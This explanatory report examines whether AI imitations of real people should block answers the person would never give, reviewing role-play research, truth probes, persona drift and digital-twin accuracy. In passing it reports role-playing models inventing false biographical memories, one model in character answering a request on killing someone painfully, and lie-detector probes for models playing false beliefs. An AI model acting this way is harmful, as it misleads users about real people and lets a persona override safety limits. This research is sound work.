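# Should an AI model imitating a real person refuse to say what that person would never say?

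## The question, and what "would never say" can mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write or speak as a particular real person. For example, a user might ask a famous author or a late grandfather a question, and the model answers in the first person. This report calls the real person, living or dead, the *source person*. It calls the text, synthetic speech or video that the model produces in that person's name an *imitation*.

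People build imitations for different purposes. Kurzweil and Story's *Chatbots of the dead* describes how Ray Kurzweil fed the letters, lecture notes and journals of his father Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970, to an algorithm and then asked it questions. It also mentions the musician Laurie Anderson, who built a program from the writing and lyrics of her late husband Lou Reed and used it as a creative collaborator. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists less intimate cases, including models of individual Supreme Court justices that predict future decisions and models of particular chess players that predict their next moves.

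Companies that offer language models already restrict what the models produce. For instance, a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, even when it is imitating a dead chemist. The *general policy* is the set of rules that apply whoever the model is imitating. The question is whether an imitation should also follow a *fidelity rule*, which blocks answers that the general policy allows but the source person would not give. *My Mother the Griefbot*, an essay in The Common Reader about chatbots of dead relatives, raises the worry as a matter of the dead person's rights: "What if they would not have answered as the algorithm insists?"

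Writers composed speeches for real people long before computers did. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, filled his account of the war between Athens and Sparta with speeches by its participants. Lehmann (2015), in *Thucydides 1.22*, gives three translations of the passage where he explains his method. In all three, Thucydides admits that neither he nor his informants could remember the exact words. He therefore had each speaker say what, in his opinion, the occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what the speaker had really said. Those two aims can conflict, since a general may well have said something that the occasion did not call for. But by his own account Thucydides at least based each speech on a real one, whereas a reader who asks a dead author a new question wants a speech that nobody ever gave.

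### Four kinds of answer

An invented novelist who died in 2016 can serve as an example of a source person. She wrote about farming and opposed advertising. She never discussed elections in public, and nobody is sure why. Ten years after her death, a language model answers readers' questions as her. *The record* is her books, essays, interviews and letters, plus any written witness accounts of her conduct.

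An *out-of-character answer* is one that conflicts with the imitated person's knowledge, recorded views or manner. An answer can be out of character, forbidden by the general policy, both or neither.

| | In character | Out of character |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed by general policy** | A story about a hard lambing season | A slogan for a brand of tractor |
| **Forbidden by general policy** | The exact poison and dose that a farmer in one of her novels puts in a neighbour's well | Abuse of migrant farm workers, whom she defended in print |

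The general policy already stops both answers in the bottom row, and nobody objects to the lambing story, so the fidelity rule concerns only the cell with the slogan. An ordinary chatbot may write tractor slogans, and this one is harmless as text. If anything is wrong with it, the problem is attributing it to her.

In the poisoned well example, the novelist knew the dose and might have explained it over dinner, but a fidelity rule can't let the imitation do the same, because it only adds refusals to those the general policy requires. Imitations of some people will therefore stay inaccurate however good the fidelity rule is. *Too Good to be Bad* (2026), a large test of language models playing villains, similarly found that the models played characters less faithfully the less moral those characters were. The models did worst with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often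 substituted crude aggression for subtler malice.

The tractor slogan is a striking example, and much of what falls in its cell is probably duller. *RoleCDE* (2026) tests models on dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with the values instilled by safety training. Mainstream models systematically made the conventionally moral choice, even when explicitly instructed to play the role. Suppose the novelist thought that tenderness towards livestock was an indulgence of people who buy their meat wrapped. A model asked about slaughter may well give a gentle, balanced answer in her name, which the general policy allows but which is out of character.

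### Six senses of the phrase

"She would never say that" can mean at least six things, and a rule that suits one of them can be absurd for another.

| Sense | A question to the novelist | Why she "would never say" the answer |
|---|---|---|
| She never did say it | "Any advice for someone starting with bees?" | Nothing in the record mentions bees |
| She could not have known it | "Should farmers ask ChatGPT when to spray?" | ChatGPT came out in 2022, six years after her death |
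| It contradicts the record | "Has advertising been good for farmers?" (answer: "Yes, very") | She argued the opposite |
| She would say it only in private | "Which of your neighbours farmed badly?" | She named him in a letter to her sister and nowhere else |
| She would decline to discuss it | "Which party should I vote for?" | She never discussed elections in public |
| She would object to being shown saying it | "Read the first page of your first novel over our supermarket's Christmas film" | The words are hers, and the film is an advertisement |

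The fact that a person never said something is a poor reason to block it. A rule that strict would permit only what Kurzweil and Story call a selective chatbot, which replies with sentences the person wrote, as the first chatbot imitating Fredric Kurzweil did. It would rule out every generative chatbot, because those compose new sentences. Some operators do promise something this strict. The organiser behind an avatar of the comic-book writer Stan Lee said, according to the Oman Observer, that it "will never say something that Stan didn't say". Yet real sentences can also mislead. If the novelist once wrote "Not while I'm alive" about selling a field, and the chatbot gives that reply when asked whether she would forgive her brother, the answer is false even though the words are hers. The bee question seems harmless, since most readers who ask it want new sentences and know that they are getting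 them.

Ignorance of later events needs more care, because not knowing a fact differs from rejecting it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) separated the two when writing test statements for models playing historical figures. One category held claims that are true today but that the person would probably have rejected. Another held modern facts that were unavailable to the person. In their example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 correctly denies all knowledge of DNA. If it declared that no such molecule could exist, it would be giving Darwin an opinion he never had. Similarly, the novelist cannot have used ChatGPT, so an anecdote about using it is out of character. But the user can explain in two sentences what it does and ask what she makes of it, and then her essays on farm machinery and farm advisers become relevant to the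 answer.

People are also ignorant of much that happened in their own lifetimes. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) built a set of questions that a role-playing model ought to turn down, using fictional characters such as Gandalf. Some questions belong to another character's world. Some contradict a line in the character's profile, for instance by calling Gandalf omnipotent when the profile rules that out. Others rest on a false premise about the story, or ask about a scene where the character was not present. Each type has a counterpart for real people. "What did you say when you collected the Nobel Prize?" is a false-premise question if the novelist never won one, and a fluent model may well invent a speech in reply.

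The bad neighbour is a harder case, since she did say it, in those words, and meant it. The answer is out of character because of who is listening. Kurzweil and Story observe that people do not speak in a single voice. They imagine someone who builds a chatbot of a grandfather and finds that his job applications sound nothing like his letters to the family. A builder who feeds all of a person's words to one model produces a chatbot that tells strangers what the real person told only a sister.

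With the supermarket film, she would have objected to how the answer was used, although nothing in the answer itself is wrong. Its sentences come from her own novel, and she read them aloud at festivals. No check on the content of answers can catch this problem, which raises the same questions of consent and control as licensing a likeness.

### Contradiction and silence

To a reader who knows her work, praise for advertising and advice on voting feel wrong in much the same way, but the evidence behind the two reactions is very different. An imitation that praises advertising contradicts statements she has made. We have no statements from her about elections, and what we can conclude from that depends on why there are none.

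Historians call this kind of reasoning an argument from silence, and it is only as strong as the expectation that the person would have spoken. Suppose the novelist gave forty interviews, all about books and sheep, and no interviewer raised politics. A novelist happy to talk politics would have left much the same record, so the silence is almost no evidence that she would refuse. Now suppose that ten interviewers asked how she voted and she changed the subject every time. If a willing speaker would dodge that question half the time, the chance of ten dodges in a row is about one in a thousand, so it is reasonable to conclude that she declined on principle. That conclusion rests on ten refusals, which are things she did, rather than on silence.

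Even a firm refusal reveals little about the opinion behind it. People commonly treat a failure to deny an unflattering claim as an admission. The psychologists Madsen and Yousefi, who model such inferences, suggest that silence often reflects a hidden conflict between a source's motives. The novelist may have had strong party loyalties but also wanted to avoid losing half her readers. Her refusals would then be good evidence that she would refuse again, but very weak evidence of how she voted.

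When a person never spoke about a subject, their actions can partly show what they would never say about it. History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Rule 10 for history of philosophy* is that silence is not louder than words. In the discussion there of John Locke, a disputed case, one contributor argues that his silence on whether the transatlantic slave trade was just can count as a form of theoretical racism. But Locke also invested in the trade and helped to write a constitution for the Carolina colony that gave owners near-absolute power over slaves. Those acts supply much of the evidence that the argument seems to draw from his silence. Likewise, if the novelist delivered leaflets for one party for thirty years, an imitation that recommends its rival contradicts what she did, even if she never said anything about elections in public.

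Anyone applying a fidelity rule can therefore treat praise for advertising as a known error. They have to guess why she kept quiet about how to vote, and they have no evidence that there was anything she would have refused to say about bees.

### Stating the rule

Let s be the source person and t the date at which the imitation is supposed to be speaking. Let c be the context, meaning the question, the listener and the occasion. The model has drafted an answer y, which makes a set of claims K(y). The rule is then:

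Block y if, for any claim k in K(y), P(s would assert k | c, t) < ε.

Here P is an estimate of plausibility between 0 and 1, and ε is a small threshold, say 0.05, that somebody has to choose.

The rule scores claims rather than wording because any long exact sentence is improbable, including the ones people really do say. Even if each word of a thirty-word sentence had a one-in-two chance of following the words before it, which is generous, the sentence would have a probability of about one in a billion. A threshold on wording would block every thoughtful paragraph and let through "Yes", even as an answer to whether advertising has been good for farmers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, where they measured how much a model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question repeatedly.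 Counting word sequences treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers, so they grouped two answers together whenever each implied the other. They broke longer passages into single factual claims before testing them.

Grouping by meaning is not quite enough. If someone asks the novelist for advice about sheep, she might say hundreds of different things, all in character but each unlikely to be the one she picks. So "would assert" has to mean, more narrowly, that she would affirm the claim as her own if somebody put it to her in this setting. "Never buy a ewe in the rain" may easily pass that test even though she would seldom have thought of it unprompted. An invented memory, such as losing forty lambs in one night, fails unless it happened.

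The claims in a long answer also have to be combined into one judgement. Multiplying their plausibilities again gives longer answers lower scores, since ten independent claims at 0.9 each come to about 0.35. With averaging, four sound paragraphs on soil can make up for one sentence praising a fertiliser brand. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trouble with overall scores, using personality traits in place of real people's opinions. A model was told to write as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One essay was even-tempered throughout and another switched between loving company and wanting to be alone, but a single overall score rated both as neutral. The paper proposes scoring each sentence instead. A fidelity rule must also act on the worst claim, which is why the formula uses "any".

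Scoring claims leaves out an imitation's form. Olteanu and colleagues separate form, which is appearance and style, from content, which is what the target might say or do. A reply that gives the novelist's real opinion of hedgerows in the tone of a press release is out of character in form. It is a bad imitation, but the rule as stated allows it because it attributes no false opinion to her.

Whether the rule allows a claim depends heavily on c and t. Suppose there is an even chance that the novelist privately favoured a certain party, and that if she did, she would have admitted it to her sister with probability 0.6 and to a stranger with probability 0.02. The plausibility of "I'd vote for them" is then 0.3 in a letter to the sister and 0.01 in a public chat. With ε at 0.05, the rule allows the claim in the letter and blocks it in the chat, although her opinion is the same in both. The rule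 is about what a person would assert, which can differ greatly from what the person believed.

Dates matter because people change their minds. If the novelist defended ripping out hedges in 1975 and spent the 1990s regretting it, an imitation that says "Hedges are a waste of good land" is faithful to her in 1975 but contradicts the record by the 1990s. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of error with characters from novels. In its example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage, which is still years away. An imitation without a fixed date can also blend a person's early and late opinions into a position the person never held. Imitating the dead involves a further choice. The model can stop at 2016, or it can speak as the novelist might have if she had lived to read this year's news. Many users will want the second, but far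 less evidence supports it.

That difficulty is general, because nobody has access to P itself. A system has only an estimate drawn from the record, and such estimates are still rough. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, cite research on "digital twins", models set up to predict one individual's answers from data about that individual, whose answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.20. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse what goes wrong when a safeguard relies on such an estimate to keep AI agents close to the predicted behaviour of a trusted person. They point out that in an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that reflects its uncertainty has to assign some probability to acts the person would never commit, because past behaviour does not rule them out, so the safeguard is loosest there. They propose replacing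 "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which in their scheme means a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain.

For the novelist, the argument implies that a threshold will work tolerably on advertising and badly on laboratory-grown meat. Her record on advertising pushes the estimated probability that she would praise it close to zero. On laboratory-grown meat, her record may leave approval at 0.4 and disapproval at 0.6, so the rule passes whichever answer the model drafts, including the one she would have found ridiculous. Raising ε to 0.5 would block the approving answer, but also many harmless remarks about bees. A single threshold cannot separate "she would not say this" from "nobody can tell", and a workable rule probably has to treat the two differently.

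### What the user gets instead

A system that blocks an answer still has to give the user some reply. Liu and colleagues accept a range of replies, including an outright refusal, an admission that the system can't answer, and a warning that the answer may be wrong. They also count needless refusal as a failure, and include ordinary questions to test for it. A system imitating a real person has four options.

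The model can make an *in-character refusal*, declining in the source person's voice as that person might have done. If a user asks how to vote, the model replies as the novelist that she keeps such things to herself. It can *step out of character* and explain, as an AI system, that the novelist never discussed elections in public and that it will not guess. It can offer a labelled guess, for example that she left nothing about bees, but her essays on orchards suggest she would have told a beginner to plant before buying a hive. Or it can answer plainly in her voice, with no label, as most imitations do now.

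Kurzweil and Story like designs that interrupt the performance. They imagine a chatbot of a dead partner that occasionally breaks character to ask how well the portrayal matches the user's memories. They also imagine one that talks about the dead person as a museum curator would, with knowledge of the archive. Because the curator doesn't speak as the dead person, it avoids most of the difficulty, but it is also no longer an imitation, and a user who wanted to talk to the novelist may not want a guide to her papers.

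In-character refusal can misrepresent the novelist or reveal something private, though it looks like the most graceful of the four. "I never talk politics" is a claim about her, so the fidelity rule applies to it. The line is well founded if she dodged the question ten times, but if nobody ever asked her, the model has invented a principle for her, though a smaller invention than a party loyalty. When the question is about the bad neighbour, a refusal in her voice such as "I wouldn't tell a stranger that" can reveal that there was somebody to name.

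## How a model is made to speak as a particular person

The out-of-character answers an imitation can produce depend on how it was built. Some systems select sentences that the person wrote. Others write new sentences, guided by passages from records of the person, a short profile or extra training. These can answer almost any question, but less of each answer comes from the records.

### Selecting the person's own sentences

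A selective chatbot works much like a search engine. Fredbot, which imitates Fredric Kurzweil, answers users' questions with relevant lines from thousands of digitised documents, according to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023). In a typical design, the program converts the question and each stored sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the sentence whose numbers are closest to the question's.

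When Fredric's granddaughter Amy asked what he loved most about music, the reply began, "Melody, the element which makes the most direct appeal, is what is generally remembered". The words are his, but they read like a line from a lecture and describe what audiences remember rather than what he loved.

A selective chatbot of the novelist could go wrong in the same way. It could also return her 1975 opinion of hedges, or name the bad neighbour to a stranger. But it could not invent a memory or give a view of ChatGPT, because the archive contains no such sentence.

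The builder can prevent some of these errors by editing the archive. After Roman Mazurenko, a technology entrepreneur, died in Moscow in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, a software developer, asked his friends and relatives for the messages he had sent them. Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead* that Kuyda gathered several thousand and left out content that was too personal. Her editing served part of the purpose of a fidelity rule before anyone had used the bot. But deletion applies to every user, so if the novelist's builder deletes the letter about the neighbour, the model can't discuss it even with the novelist's sister.

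A selective chatbot cannot easily decline a question, because some stored sentence is always the closest match. A question about laboratory-grown meat may bring back a remark about hens. The builder can set a minimum closeness, below which the program shows a message saying that it has no suitable reply. Unless the archive contains such a message, somebody has to write one, and it will not be in the novelist's words.

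Kurzweil and Story class the first Mazurenko bot as selective and later versions as generative. According to The Verge, as quoted by Best Practice AI, the first model tried to match Mazurenko's messages to what users typed, and its successor could recombine snippets of them into new sentences. Users may not notice the difference. In Longreads (2016), someone who had talked to the bot was struck that "the phrases he speaks are really his", while Quartz describes a bot that could hold "entirely new conversations".

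Sisto reports that an acquaintance asked the bot whether God and the soul exist. It said no and added, "Only sadness." Sisto thinks Mazurenko had probably revealed his atheism in his chats. The acquaintance could not tell from the reply whether the bot had selected words Mazurenko wrote, perhaps about something else, or generated a phrase he may never have used.

### Generating from passages or a profile

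A builder who wants new sentences can keep the search step and add a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds the passages closest to the user's question and pastes them into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer as the source person. Wellyanto and colleagues built such a system from ten years of one author's private messages. In a small test, the author's friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in only 13 of 20 rounds.

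If a reader asks about advertising, the search finds the novelist's essays against it, and the model would have to contradict the text in its prompt to praise advertising. If the reader asks about laboratory-grown meat, the search returns passages about something else, so the model answers from its general training, just as fluently.

Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, measured how much difference the record makes. They collected interviews with 1,000 public figures and tested imitations of 100 of them, using GPT-4.1 and varying only the prompt. The test questions came from each person's most recent interviews, which the imitation had not received. Three other models counted the answers that contradicted facts from those interviews about the person, including their beliefs and experiences.

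| Material in the prompt | Contradictions (GPT-4o as judge) | Contradictions (Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge) | Contradictions (Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 7.1% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Name and Wikipedia profile | 6.3% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| 100 past answers, retrieved for each question | 6.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 past answers, in date order | 5.7% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

The three judges' error rates differ too much to quote a single figure. All three found fewer errors when the model had a thousand real answers than when it had only a name, and two put the reduction at over a third. A Wikipedia profile barely helped, presumably because the model had already learned most of what was in it.

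Retrieving relevant answers prevented fewer contradictions than supplying a long history. One likely reason is that an answer about farming can also contradict a fact about the person's family, which a search for farming would miss. The count would also normally exclude invented opinions on subjects the person never discussed, because the judges labelled an answer "neutral" when the known facts neither supported nor contradicted it. Even the best row is therefore weak evidence of how an imitation behaves on those subjects.

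Many imitations use only a written description of the person, with no passages. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a prompt for Darwin that places him in Victorian England around 1882 and describes his style as careful, modest and hedged when he speculates. It lists things he knows, including natural selection and geology, and things he doesn't, such as DNA. With prompts like this, the model identified itself as the right person every time they asked who it was.

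The Darwin prompt contains almost none of Darwin's opinions, so the model has to supply them. It can do this because it was trained on his books and a great deal of writing about him. For the novelist, the model would have only a few reviews to draw on. For somebody's grandfather, it would have nothing, and it would answer like a typical man of his age and country.

The same prompt instructs the model never to break character or mention that it is an AI. Builders add these instructions for realism, but a model that follows them can't step out of character to say that the record doesn't contain an answer. It must either answer or decline as Darwin.

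A model can start imitating a real person without being given a name. Sturgeon and colleagues also gave a model up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a person's life without saying whose life it was. With all 32 in the prompt, the model took on the right identity in about half of its answers on average. It did so in 80 to 100% of answers for the most famous people and in none for obscure ones. This built on work by Betley and colleagues, who found in December 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of facts can make it adopt a much broader persona. Each fact can be harmless on its own, but together they can fit a notorious person, whose outlook the model then adopts. A company that applied a fidelity rule only when a user typed a real person's name would miss such cases.

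### Training on the person

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. This changes the model's internal weights, so the persona no longer depends only on the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the novelist's letters would quickly pick up her sentence rhythms and favourite words because they appear in every letter, whereas her opinion of a particular fertiliser might appear only once.

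When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people's interviews, it picked up how they talked but was less consistent with the facts about them than a model given the interviews in its prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on one volunteer's messages, in which fine-tuning did better on everyday chat style and retrieval did better on opinions and preferences. A model fine-tuned to imitate a novelist may therefore sound like her but get her views wrong, and readers who know only her style will have trouble noticing.

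Training "on a person" often involves little that the person wrote. For *Character-LLM*, an early and influential attempt, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained separate models to play Beethoven, Julius Caesar, Martin Luther King and six others, some of them fictional. They started from each character's profile, usually the Wikipedia page, and had GPT-3.5 list scenes likely to have happened, then expand each into a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. They trained each model on 1,400 to 2,200 of these invented scenes.

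The method produced vivid answers, some of them false. Asked about his parents, the model trained to imitate Beethoven said that his father had beaten him for mistakes and that his mother had helped him through his early years in Vienna by working there as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues present the exchange as a success because it sounds more like a person remembering than like an encyclopedia.

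Character-LLM tries to prevent one kind of out-of-character answer. A model trained on internet text can write computer code, which Beethoven could not do. To address this, the training data includes fewer than 100 "protective experiences" per character, scenes in which someone subtly tries to provoke the character into saying things the real person would not. The provoker might bring up a relationship that never existed or an object from a later century. The character responds with ignorance and bewilderment, or with anger if the real person would have lost their temper.

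The example scenes taught the model to refuse in character even on topics they didn't cover. When an interviewer asked how to write a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven model trained without the scenes answered, while the one trained with them apologised and said it didn't understand.

However, protective experiences mainly stop a model from saying things the person could not have known, and do much less to stop it from contradicting the person's convictions. The novelist's builder could write a hundred scenes in which she is baffled by smartphones without making the model any less likely to praise advertising. Shao and colleagues found that their models did better than others of the same size on personality, memory and avoiding anachronisms, but had trouble reflecting the characters' values. This finding is tentative, because the judge was GPT-3.5 and the researchers suspected that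 short answers might have lowered the scores.

Deeper character training is meant to instil the person's outlook as well. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version called Open Character Training, which Maiya and colleagues published in 2025. The builder writes a short "constitution" that describes the character's voice and worldview. A second model writes answers that follow it, and the model being trained is made more likely to give those answers than its own out-of-character ones. Finally, it trains on descriptions of itself written in the character's voice.

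Here the builder's summary largely replaces the record. If the novelist's constitution says that she distrusted all commerce, when she distrusted only advertising, the error will affect the model's answers about markets, shops and wages. With retrieval, a bad passage mostly affects answers to the questions for which it is retrieved.

### What the model represents as true

A model playing Darwin may assert things that science has since refuted. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether the role changes only the output, or also what the model internally treats as true. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each they sorted statements by two questions: whether the statement is true today, and whether the persona would have endorsed it. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

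| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is within the top row. Both kinds of statement are false, so if the model treats statements about the aether differently from those about the orbiting Sun, the difference probably comes from the role it is playing.

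The researchers looked inside the model with linear truth probes, which are simple classifiers. They fed the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed the end of each. They then found the weighted sum of those numbers that best separated the two groups, and applied the same weights to new statements. They set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

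They also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, they put one of the persona's false beliefs into the conversation as something the model had already said, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the belief, to see whether the model would reason from it.

Simple fine-tuning, on 300 answers that another model had written in character, changed the model's output far more than it changed the probe readings. On Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models tested, the scores of the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale. The model defended those beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. After Open Character Training, the scores rose by about 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. Prompts alone also moved the scores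 little towards "true", although they lowered the scores of the persona's false beliefs less than those of other falsehoods.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on harmful material such as bad medical advice, which is known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities then rose by 0.28, more than any persona's beliefs did. Extra training can evidently change what a model treats as true, though playing a historical figure mostly doesn't.

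The fine-tuned Darwin's answers about the aether show how a shallow persona behaves in conversation. He first stated that the aether fills all of space and carries light. When the user expressed doubt, he withdrew the claim but kept Darwin's voice, saying that he was no physicist and that the question was "quite beyond my competence".

That reply could be good acting, since Darwin was modest and the aether was not his field. The wider pattern is harder to explain that way. The fine-tuned models defended the personas' beliefs 65% of the time when those beliefs are true today, but only 14% of the time when they are false. Darwin could not have known in 1882 which of his beliefs would turn out to be true, so that would not have determined how firmly he defended them. The model's modern knowledge seems to affect which of the persona's beliefs it gives up.

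Under a fidelity rule, an imitation must stay faithful beyond its first answer. The novelist's imitation might condemn advertising and then back down as soon as a user mentions that experts disagree, although she argued the point for forty years. Deeper training would make it less likely to back down but also somewhat less accurate. The models with Open Character Training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. An imitation of Darwin is faithful when it denies continental drift, which he would have rejected, but not when it denies DNA, which he had never heard of.

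Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to anything like belief. They trained their probe on plain facts and applied it to old scientific theories, which are false but plausible. On the larger model, the probe worked on chat-style text only when they read the deeper layers of the network. A statement's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it, with a correlation of 0.21.

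von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give further reason for caution. They point out that Sturgeon and colleagues placed the false statements in the user's part of the conversation, which leaves open whether the model would have made them itself. They therefore collected answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight existing probes on them. A probe trained on similar plain facts scored 0.61 at separating true answers from false ones within the same role, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

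But their own probe, which they trained partly on cases where the instructions called for a false answer, scored 0.98. So a model playing a part still represents the difference between true and false, and the cruder probe missed it. This supports Sturgeon and colleagues' main conclusion about prompted role-play but casts doubt on exact readings such as 0.05. It does not settle what deeper training does, because von Klinski and colleagues created their characters with prompts alone.

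### How imitations fade

Most of these tests involve a question or two, but people may talk for hours with a model imitating a dead relative or a favourite author. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models, each playing eight fictional characters. At intervals they measured how well the model maintained the character's knowledge, style and identity.

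All three declined. The characters drifted towards the model's ordinary assistant persona rather than changing at random, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved the same way. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from the assistant's. Even the longest conversation took up less than three-quarters of the text that the model could handle, and the description of the character stayed in the prompt throughout. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's effect.

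Models also stayed in character longer when users interviewed the characters about themselves than when users asked for recipes and travel plans. An imitation of the novelist will probably be more consistent when discussing her childhood than when planning a vegetable garden. After eighty rounds of garden planning, it may give only a chatbot's standard advice.

Fading also changed what the characters refused. Early on, they were more willing than the plain assistant to answer harmful requests, and they became more cautious as the conversation continued. At the start of a conversation, one model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds. Fading can make an imitation safer under the general policy and also less faithful.

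Larger models faded less, but even the largest faded measurably. The characters were fictional, the researchers scripted the users' side, and very few real conversations run to 100 rounds. Newer models may well stay in character for longer. But a builder who tests an imitation only with single questions will miss the errors that appear late in a conversation, when the user has had the most time to forget that they are talking to an imitation of the novelist.

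## How accurately models predict one person's views

An imitation can stay in character for a hundred rounds and still attribute the wrong opinions to the person it imitates. How often this happens depends on how well the model can predict what that person thinks. A fidelity rule depends on the same ability, because it blocks an answer only when the model estimates that the person would be very unlikely to give it.

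Researchers test this ability with digital twins. They collect a lot of information about each of many volunteers, hold back some of the volunteers' answers, and have each person's twin predict them. The published scores can be confusing. For twins of the same group of people, one team reported 88% and another reported 0.20, because they measured different things.

### How to score a digital twin

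For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Each person spent almost two and a half hours on the surveys. The researchers built a twin of each person by pasting their answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini. They left out 88 of the answers and asked the twin to supply them. Those answers came from classic experiments on biased judgement and from a study of which products people would buy at which prices.

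*Raw accuracy* measures how close a twin's answer comes to the person's. On a yes-or-no question, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. On a question with a scale, the formula is:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

Each twin, a model imitating a real person, was scored on how close its answers came to that person's own. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the score was 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, but random guessing scored only 12.5 points lower, at 59.2%, because the formula gives credit for near misses.

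People are not perfectly consistent either. When the same volunteers answered the 88 questions again some weeks later, their new answers predicted their old ones with 81.7% accuracy. *Relative accuracy* divides the twin's score, here 72%, by the person's own, which gives 88%. Reports often quote only the raw and relative figures, but dividing the raw figure by the relative one gives people's self-consistency (0.72/0.88, or about 82%). A relative accuracy of 88% doesn't mean that the twins got 88% of the answers right. Random guessing would have a relative accuracy of 72%.

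*Correlation across individuals* measures whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people. On a given question, it compares whether people who gave higher answers than others also have twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Accuracy and correlation can lead to opposite conclusions about how well a model predicts a person's views. Suppose five writers, including the invented novelist, rate the statement "Advertising has been good for farmers" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

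| | Real answer | Average answer for everyone | Twins that run two points high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer C | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer D | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| The novelist | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Raw accuracy** | | 80% | 67% |
| **Correlation** | | none | 1.0 |

Giving everyone the average answer scores 80% without using any information about any of the writers. That answer is useless as a guide to the novelist, because it would make her say that advertising had good and bad sides. The twins in the last column score lower, but they correctly show her as far more hostile to advertising than the others, which is the information needed to apply a fidelity rule.

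Raw accuracy is nevertheless the figure usually quoted. In *Mind the Gaps*, Dahiya (2026) reports a score of 0.775 for a product of Semilattice, a company that predicts how audiences will respond, and calls raw accuracy the settled measure of how closely a model matches an individual. Dahiya also concedes that a model can score well on it while erasing the differences between people.

### Twins built from interviews

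*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that twins can predict a person's views. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, on subjects from their life stories to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. To create each twin, the researchers gave a model one person's interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to imitate that person.

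In the first version of the study, the twins' relative accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for judging AI copies of people, compares this with about 70% for twins that had only demographic facts, and so values the interview at roughly 15 points. Park and colleagues later reran the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added some useful baselines. This time they counted how often the twin chose exactly the same option as the person:

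| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and party were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The best twins beat that baseline by 13.5 points, two-thirds of the 20.2-point gap between it and the person's own consistency. They therefore predicted real differences between individuals, which is the strongest evidence that a fidelity rule could work on some questions the person never answered.

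Park and colleagues also found that participants had directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions during their interviews and had given some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had little information beyond general knowledge about people.

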